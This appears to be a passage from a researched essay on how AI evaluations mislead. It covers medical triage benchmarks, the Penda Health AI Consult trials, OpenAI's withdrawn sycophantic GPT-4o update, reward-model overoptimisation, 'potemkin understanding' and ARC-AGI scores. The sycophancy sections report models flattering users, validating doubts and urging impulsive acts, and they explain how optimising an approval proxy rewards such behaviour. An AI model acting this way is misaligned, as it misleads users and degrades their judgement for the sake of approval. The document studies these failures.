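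| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | 20.8% | 50.0% |

This time free answers looked worse. But in the patient-style condition, every answer that counted as under-triage had received a C, and the advice in these answers was typically to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models' advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The judging models often marked this as C because they had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore conditional advice.

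Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn their general claim that natural conversation restores performance, and they changed "not model capability" in the title to "not only model capability". They also acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. So their results are good evidence that the 51.6% figure depends on the format and on a few cases, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe.

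The correct answers are also disputed. The physician who audited a sample of the new responses did not agree that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department. Ramaswamy's three physicians had agreed closely with one another, but they worked from the same set of guidelines.

About 60% of the free answers in the second experiment made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% included a question for the patient. This is some reason to expect newer models to be better than those in the Oxford trial at getting missing details from people, but a test that ends after one message can't measure whether they are. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that the model's questions can be answered before anyone scores the model.

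Confidence ratings, which the original prompt also required, don't seem to help users spot the errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used a similar four-letter format for psychiatric cases. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 that under-triaged an emergency.

One finding from Ramaswamy and colleagues doesn't depend on the letters. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests, which have no bearing on how much danger the patient is in.

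### The same model in the hands of clinicians

Triage tools that real patients use have a somewhat better record. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), a systematic review, reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, with no serious harm attributed to the tools. The studies define under-triage differently, so their rates can't be fairly compared. In one study, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies had no emergency department visit within 48 hours, and even correct advice can't help patients who don't act on it.

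Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gives the AI's advice to the clinician instead. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult sends their notes to GPT-4o at several points in the visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Red opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The Oxford trial also used GPT-4o, but at Penda a trained person decides which symptoms to record, and the colour shows which advice matters most.

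*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits. Penda had randomly given half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. The notes from the AI Consult group showed 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, with about one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits.

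The gain depended heavily on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, while Penda was still fixing the tool's delays, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could easily be chance. Penda then coached its staff and showed clinicians how they ranked on the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red signal. No one could have predicted the difference between the two periods from GPT-4o's exam scores.

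Ranking clinicians on red signals could also lead them to clear signals by improving the notes without improving the care, an example of Goodhart's law. The reviewing physicians saw only the notes, so they could have missed this. They agreed only modestly about what counted as an error, although random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one. OpenAI funded the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis.

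The patients themselves reported little difference. When Penda called eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered.

### A trial with patient outcomes

The main outcome of a later trial at Penda was patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a harmful event such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing the patient's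 group.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585.

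After adjustment, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, which is compatible with either a useful reduction or a small increase. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

The clinicians' written work did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times higher with AI Consult, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times higher. The University of Birmingham's headline for this result was *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so part of the improvement may be GPT-4o's writing. The trial found no significant change in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly.

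Much of the advice went unused, as it had in Oxford. The panel examined 1,000 red warnings and considered 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought the clinician's decision to follow it or not was justified in only 28.4%. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

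Some benefits would be hard to see in a 14-day failure rate. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says she would have sent the child home on any other day, but credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. This is one case, and her own judgement is the only evidence of what would have happened without the tool.

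GPT-4o is also an old model now. OpenAI reports that its later model o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, OpenAI's own health benchmark, but that doesn't mean patients' health improved. Hospital admissions and deaths would be the most convincing measures, but they are rare in primary care. In the trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group were admitted to hospital or died. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients, and Agweyu and colleagues decided not to extend the trial.

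## Answers that users approve of and answers that help them

Developers use approval as a proxy for benefit, both to train models and to test them, because it is easier to measure. Users can rate an answer with one click, while finding out whether a chatbot makes people healthier can take thousands of patients and weeks of follow-up. The risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when the facts don't justify it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

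### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts. OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good responses and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, these are rated using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's behavior depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight it gives each one.

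The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using customer feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't give the weights of the reward signals.

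A made-up example shows how a change in weights could have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, so training makes flattery more likely.

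OpenAI's tests before the release gave little warning. Its offline evaluations, which are benchmarks for areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. But training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up, so good thumbs ratings were weak evidence that the answers had improved in any other way.

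OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it among its release checks. It had to weigh a few subjective doubts against favourable numbers, and it released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it.

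The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It now says that releasing the update was "the wrong call". In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Users who approve of a plan to confront their boss usually haven't carried it out yet, so their ratings can't reflect how it turned out.

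### How optimising a proxy can make answers worse

Training a model on user approval changes its answers. If flattery earns approval, each round of training can produce more flattery, so the approval score rises as the problem gets worse, which is an example of Goodhart's law. MedQA's omission of the conversation with the patient is different because it doesn't make that conversation any worse.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise another model to score well on it. Checking the results with people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They treated the gold model's score as the true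 quality of an answer and a smaller model's score as a proxy for it.

The simplest way to optimise for a proxy is best-of-*n* sampling. The system writes *n* answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far this moves the system from its ordinary behaviour, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n*,

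KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and *d* = √KL.

Picking the best of 4 answers gives a KL of 0.64 and a *d* of 0.80. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a *d* of only about 3.2. Gao and colleagues found that true quality followed

quality = *d*(*a* − *b*·*d*),

where zero is the average quality of the system's ordinary answers. The number *a* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *b* sets how quickly further optimisation eats into the gain.

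If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, quality is 0.9 at *d* = 1 and 2.1 at *d* = 3. It peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5, falls to 2.1 at *d* = 7 and reaches zero at *d* = 10, where the selected answers are no better than ones picked at random. The proxy score rises throughout, so someone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

These values of *a* and *b* are only for illustration. To reach *d* = 5 with best-of-*n*, the system would have to write about 200 billion answers to each prompt, but Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000. For some reward models, they saw quality peak and then fall within that range, so *b* was larger relative to *a* than it is here. They chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used for GPT-4o, follows a different curve, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), but quality still rises and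 then falls.

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then a gain in true quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors have some other distribution or something else is going wrong. For example, the highest-scoring answers may have a feature that raises the proxy score but lowers quality, as flattery might.

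More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true quality can improve when the reward model has learned from *M* comparisons. Roughly, the limit is proportional to

√min(log *M*, KL).

While KL is below log *M*, further optimisation can improve the answers. Once KL passes log *M*, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and optimising further risks making the answers worse. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on improvement by only about 40%. In the experiments, which again used a large reward model in place of people, the best quality reached grew with *M* in close agreement with this formula. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log *M* fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

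Neither experiment tested whether approval is a good proxy for benefit. Each "gold" model is a reward model, so both papers measure what goes wrong when a system optimises for a poor prediction of approval. The people in OpenAI's A/B test did like the new GPT-4o. If they approved of answers that were bad for them, predicting their ratings more accurately would not have solved the problem.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

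Several experiments have compared what people think of a flattering assistant with what happens to them after using it. The best known is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tested 11 models on requests for personal advice, and the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

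In the most realistic of three experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots for eight rounds. Both chatbots were GPT-4o with different instructions, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The sycophantic one had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other as unreasonable and unjustified. People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

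The other two experiments used imaginary quarrels, and their effects on judgement were larger. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

It is harder to say whether the sycophantic chatbot made people's judgement worse. The forum had judged the imaginary quarrels, but the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live experiment. Nobody knew who had been right, so some participants may have owed no apology. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The difference between the groups could therefore come from one chatbot's flattery, the other's disapproval or both.

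Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng and Lee, did include a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result is a reason to think that the disapproving chatbot accounts for part of the difference they found.

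Ibrahim and colleagues ran their main experiment for three weeks with 1,364 participants. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than those who used the neutral one. But by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, though they did not spend less time with other people. The researchers think that an assistant that always seems understanding makes friends and family seem less so by comparison. The difference in satisfaction was small, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

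In a related experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested chatbots that behaved as if they wanted a relationship with the user. The chatbots improved people's mood at first, but the improvement faded, and after a month the researchers found no effect on emotional or social health.

Tasks with a known right answer don't require anyone to judge who was right in a quarrel. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with the help of a chatbot. The default replies of a popular chatbot made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot can do this without saying anything false. Suppose the rule is "rising numbers" and somebody guesses "rising even numbers". If the chatbot offers 2, 4, 6 and then 10, 20, 30, both examples fit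 the rule, but they also fit the wrong guess. Only an example such as 1, 3, 5 would expose the mistake. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) tested novices on a problem-solving task and found that a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of their wrong beliefs.

Not every study finds that flattery changes what people do. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with three versions given special instructions, one "objective" and two sycophantic. On factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. About 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four, and another 198 used one to get feedback on their emails. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others,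 but the researchers found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions or in how good their final emails were.

Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version in each study, so they could have missed moderate effects. The emails were graded by a language model, and a complaint about the wrong pair of headphones gives flattery little chance to do damage. Even so, users rated the most sycophantic version no higher than the ordinary model. People seem to penalize an assistant for disagreeing with them more reliably than they reward it for extra flattery.

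### The case for trusting users' approval

There is still a good case for relying on users' approval, because people usually know more than a software company about what they need from a conversation. Somebody who has just lost a job may want comfort tonight and career advice next week. A developer that withholds the comfort for the person's own good is being paternalistic, because it replaces their judgement about their life with its own. Users' reactions are also evidence of how well an assistant is working. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback was one of the signals that exposed the problem with the April update. When people call the objective assistant disrespectful, they may be pointing out a real fault.

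Some users value the agreeable style. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) studied users' posts about ChatGPT and found that many treated it as an accessible source of therapeutic support, although others complained that its feedback was meaningless because it praised everything. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which the biologist Shaoshuai Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could also reduce the empathy and ease of use that attract people to these systems. Cheng and colleagues accept in their published response, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that the right amount of agreement depends on whether the AI is acting as an adviser, an editor or an assistant.

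Users who mistake an overly agreeable reply for an impartial opinion haven't chosen comfort over honesty. The charge of paternalism assumes that users can tell the difference, but often they can't. Stanford (2026) reports that participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues seemed unable to recognise when a chatbot was being overly agreeable. The models rarely told people outright that they were right. For example, one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the model replied that his actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

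Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to testing an informed choice. They had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and then pick one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objective advice. Many people apparently want to feel understood and know that they are choosing this. But nearly half chose a different chatbot, so a single default that maximises average approval would serve them badly.

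Warning people about sycophancy may not be enough to protect them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who reason perfectly from the evidence they receive. Those who suspected the chatbot of sycophancy formed firm false beliefs much less often than those who didn't, but still more often than if the chatbot's errors had been unrelated to their opinions. Real people may reason less carefully than these simulated users, but they may also ask a friend for a second opinion.

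Users also want conflicting things. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. A developer that makes its model franker may be following that preference, even if ratings drop. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel, the other person doesn't rate the chatbot, so the user's choices can't settle whether the advice was good for both of them. Approval is good evidence about whether an answer was clear or a conversation pleasant, but much weaker evidence about advice whose results come later or affect somebody else.

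### Changes to testing since the withdrawal

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B test looks good and the evidence is only qualitative. It promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, for some updates, to let volunteers try a model early. Its first account had already promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, and to offer several personalities, which partly answers the worry about paternalism. Both accounts appeared within about a week of the withdrawal, so they describe plans and can't show how well the new tests work.

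Researchers have since developed ways to measure sycophancy separately from approval. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rate a chatbot on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Chatbots designed to be sycophantic were rated much higher on the first two, but only moderately higher on excitement. Evaluators can therefore use the scale to distinguish an enthusiastic assistant from one that agrees with everything. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) instead proposes changing how models are trained on human preferences, by adding a constraint that stops this training from making a model agree with users' opinions more often than it did before.

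Naveed and Fain's results suggest that the problem continued after the April update. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time with no special instructions and 54.8% of the time when instructed to be objective. A short set of instructions can therefore remove much of the agreement, but Naveed and Fain's participants liked the result less. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model and was tested outside ChatGPT, so the figures don't show how OpenAI's main product behaves.

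## Correct answers as evidence that a model understands a concept

When a student passes a well-designed exam in game theory, a teacher can usually conclude that the student understands game theory. People often draw the same conclusion about a language model that passes. That conclusion can be false even if the model's answers are useful and please readers. Researchers have tested it by asking models to use concepts they had just defined correctly, and by asking for the rules behind their answers to puzzles.

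### Why a few questions are enough for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, begin by explaining why exams work for people. They treat a concept as a set of rules that separates valid examples from invalid ones, such as haikus from other poems. Nobody could check a student's judgment of every possible poem, but people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the mistake.

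Stated formally, an interpretation *f* gives each relevant piece of text a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. Let *c* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* for which

if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

In other words, a person who answers every keystone question correctly must have the right interpretation.

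Suppose people had only two wrong ideas about haikus: that the pattern is 5-8-5, or that any three-line poem qualifies. A single 5-8-5 poem would then be a keystone, because people with either idea would wrongly accept it. A model might correctly reject that poem but also reject every haiku about trains. It would pass the test despite misinterpreting the concept, because no person makes that mistake, so the test doesn't check for it.

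Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still score about 95% on other questions of the same kind. But inferring that it can also use the ideas elsewhere requires assuming that the exam would reveal its misunderstandings.

### Defining a concept and using it

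To test that assumption, the researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each concept, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The definition served as the keystone. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

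- In classification, the model said whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students and Reddit posts labelled by psychologists.
- In generation, the model wrote a new instance that also met some extra conditions, such as using dialogue or including the word "gravity".
- In editing, the model changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

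When models had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks for it. For classification, the paper reports a failure rate of 0.55, but this is double the actual share of wrong answers, scaled so that guessing gives a rate of 1. The models therefore misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. Results varied a lot between models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23% of the generation tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62%.

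In one case, GPT-4o clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When it had to follow the scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme. When asked about those words, it seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that gives wrong answers may have a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept, or several ideas that conflict. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether the text was an example. On average, the second answer contradicted the first in 11% of cases (0.22 after the same doubling). GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and o3-mini in only 1.5%.

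A more general version of this test starts from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on many subjects. When a model answers a question correctly, it has to write five related questions, answer them, and mark its own answers in a separate query. The researchers also had the models write slightly wrong answers and mark those, because otherwise a model that marked every answer correct would look perfectly consistent.

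In the paper's worked example, Claude had to say how two people are related if they share great-grandparents but have different grandparents, and it correctly chose "second cousins". Claude then wrote a related question, in which someone at a family reunion says that their father's grandfather and your mother's grandfather were brothers. Claude answered that the two of you would be third cousins, but when it had to mark its own answer, it disagreed.

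The answer was right, and Claude was wrong to reject it. The brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins, and the two people at the reunion are one generation further down, so they are third cousins. Mancoridis and colleagues still count Claude's marking error as a misunderstanding, because a model that understood cousins would neither give a wrong answer nor reject a right one.

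Across all the models, the mark differed from the expected one in 31% of cases (0.62 after doubling). The paper calls this a lower bound on misunderstanding because the test misses wrong answers that the model marks as right.

### Weak points in the potemkin tests

The definition is a questionable keystone, because plenty of students can recite a definition they can't apply. To address this, Mancoridis and colleagues added classification questions to the keystone. Models that passed the longer test were only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. But a model that is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Occasional random mistakes would also explain why adding the classification questions made little difference.

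The argument is about how models differ from people, so people's scores on the same tasks would be useful. The researchers instead give examples of failures that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. The rhyme examples are convincing, but some of the other tasks are hard for reasons that have little to do with the concept. One prompt asks for a 3×3 table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. Someone who knows what Pareto optimality means could still get this wrong.

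The lower bound also depends on treating every disagreement as a misunderstanding. A model could disagree with itself because it miscounted the generations or because the question it wrote was ambiguous, so the true rate of misunderstanding could be below 31%.

The two self-contradiction tests also rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o contradicted themselves most often about their own examples, but were among the three best models at marking their own answers. Gemini 2.0 did well on the first test but worst on the second. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, their rankings should agree more closely, although the tests used different concepts.

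The original results are therefore good evidence that these models could define a concept correctly and still misuse it. They are weaker evidence about how often the cause was a misunderstanding that no person would have. The models are now old, and it is unclear how the best models of 2026 would do on the same tasks. Research with abstract puzzles includes some newer models and gives a partial answer.

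### The rules behind puzzle answers

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to reveal. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) family. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid (*The ConceptARC Benchmark*, 2023). ConceptARC has 480 of these puzzles, covering 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside".

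Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They presented the grids either as images or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 standing for each colour. The models had to give the finished grid and state the rule in words. The researchers judged whether each rule used the idea the puzzle's designers intended, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or didn't fit them at all.

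One puzzle shows a row of colours, each represented by a digit, and the intended rule is to output the middle colour. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent digits, sort them and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. This fits the examples and gives the right answer. But the digits are arbitrary labels, so the rule could fail if somebody numbered the colours differently.

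When o3 received the tasks as text and could run Python code, it produced the correct grid in 75.6% of them, slightly more than the 73% for people. However, about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The table compares the share of correct grids with the share of intended rules, including those given with incorrect grids. For text, the second share combines the rates that Beger and colleagues report separately for correct and incorrect grids.

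| Model, with Python | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

If understanding means finding the intended rule, accuracy in text overstated how much o3 and Gemini understood. It was about right for Claude, because Claude often found the intended rule and then got the grid wrong. With images, accuracy understated how much all three models understood, because they often misread the size of a grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place. About half of o3's image responses contained such an error.

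The comparison with people has gaps. The human participants saw only images, so they couldn't have used the order of the digits, and nobody knows whether they would have with text. The data include human rules only for correct grids, and about 19% of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Beger and colleagues reply that other people had used scores on the text version to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions. The unintended rules undermine that claim regardless of what people would do with digits.

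A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the grid. The rule matched the grid in over 90% of the responses the researchers could check, so the two were related, but both could still come from a process that the rule doesn't describe. When the researchers ran 48 tasks three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. The overall percentages varied much less between runs than the results for individual puzzles.

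### Evidence from newer models

If a model relies on the digits in a puzzle, changing them should lower its score. Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, after replacing each digit with a symbol such as "!" or "?". Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. It also fell on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues conclude that training had fitted the model too closely to the usual digits. But the model may also read rows of punctuation less accurately than rows of digits, which would lower the score even if it never used numerical shortcuts.

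In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tested recent open-weight models on them. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%.

If the model had known each rule either perfectly or not at all, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If it had made random mistakes at the same rate on every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% (0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). The actual figure is between the two, which suggests that the model knew some rules well and others only partly. Faulty puzzles are unlikely to explain most of the failures, because for 68.9% of the puzzles at least one model solved all ten grids.

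Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. In Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar activity even when their rules were quite different. In up to 73.4% of comparisons, a puzzle's activity was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation, compared with 50% by chance. The model may therefore have a general idea of "moving an object" that it applies unreliably. But the researchers haven't shown that the model uses this activity to solve the puzzles.

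Some 2026 models still give correct answers without reliably applying the rule behind them. Mondorf and colleagues left out the strongest models, so these results don't show how large the gap is in those models. Unlike the potemkin study, they also don't compare a model's ability to define a concept with its ability to use it.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The third version of the benchmark replaces the grid puzzles with small, unfamiliar games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by playing. Scores compare the number of actions a model needs on each level with the median number among the people who completed that level.

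On 3 September 2026, the organisation that runs the benchmark published two results for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other. The difference was in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what the model can remember:

- The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. The model can write notes for itself, and it keeps only the notes that it chooses to carry forward.
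- The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long.

The two headline scores also came from runs with different levels of reasoning effort. When both runs used the maximum, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter.

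OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same problem in July. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with it.

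The adapter doesn't reveal the rules of the games, and people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so 99.9% seems the better guide to whether Astra can work out how these games operate. The lower score, 62.7%, is a better guide to how Astra compares with other models under equal conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

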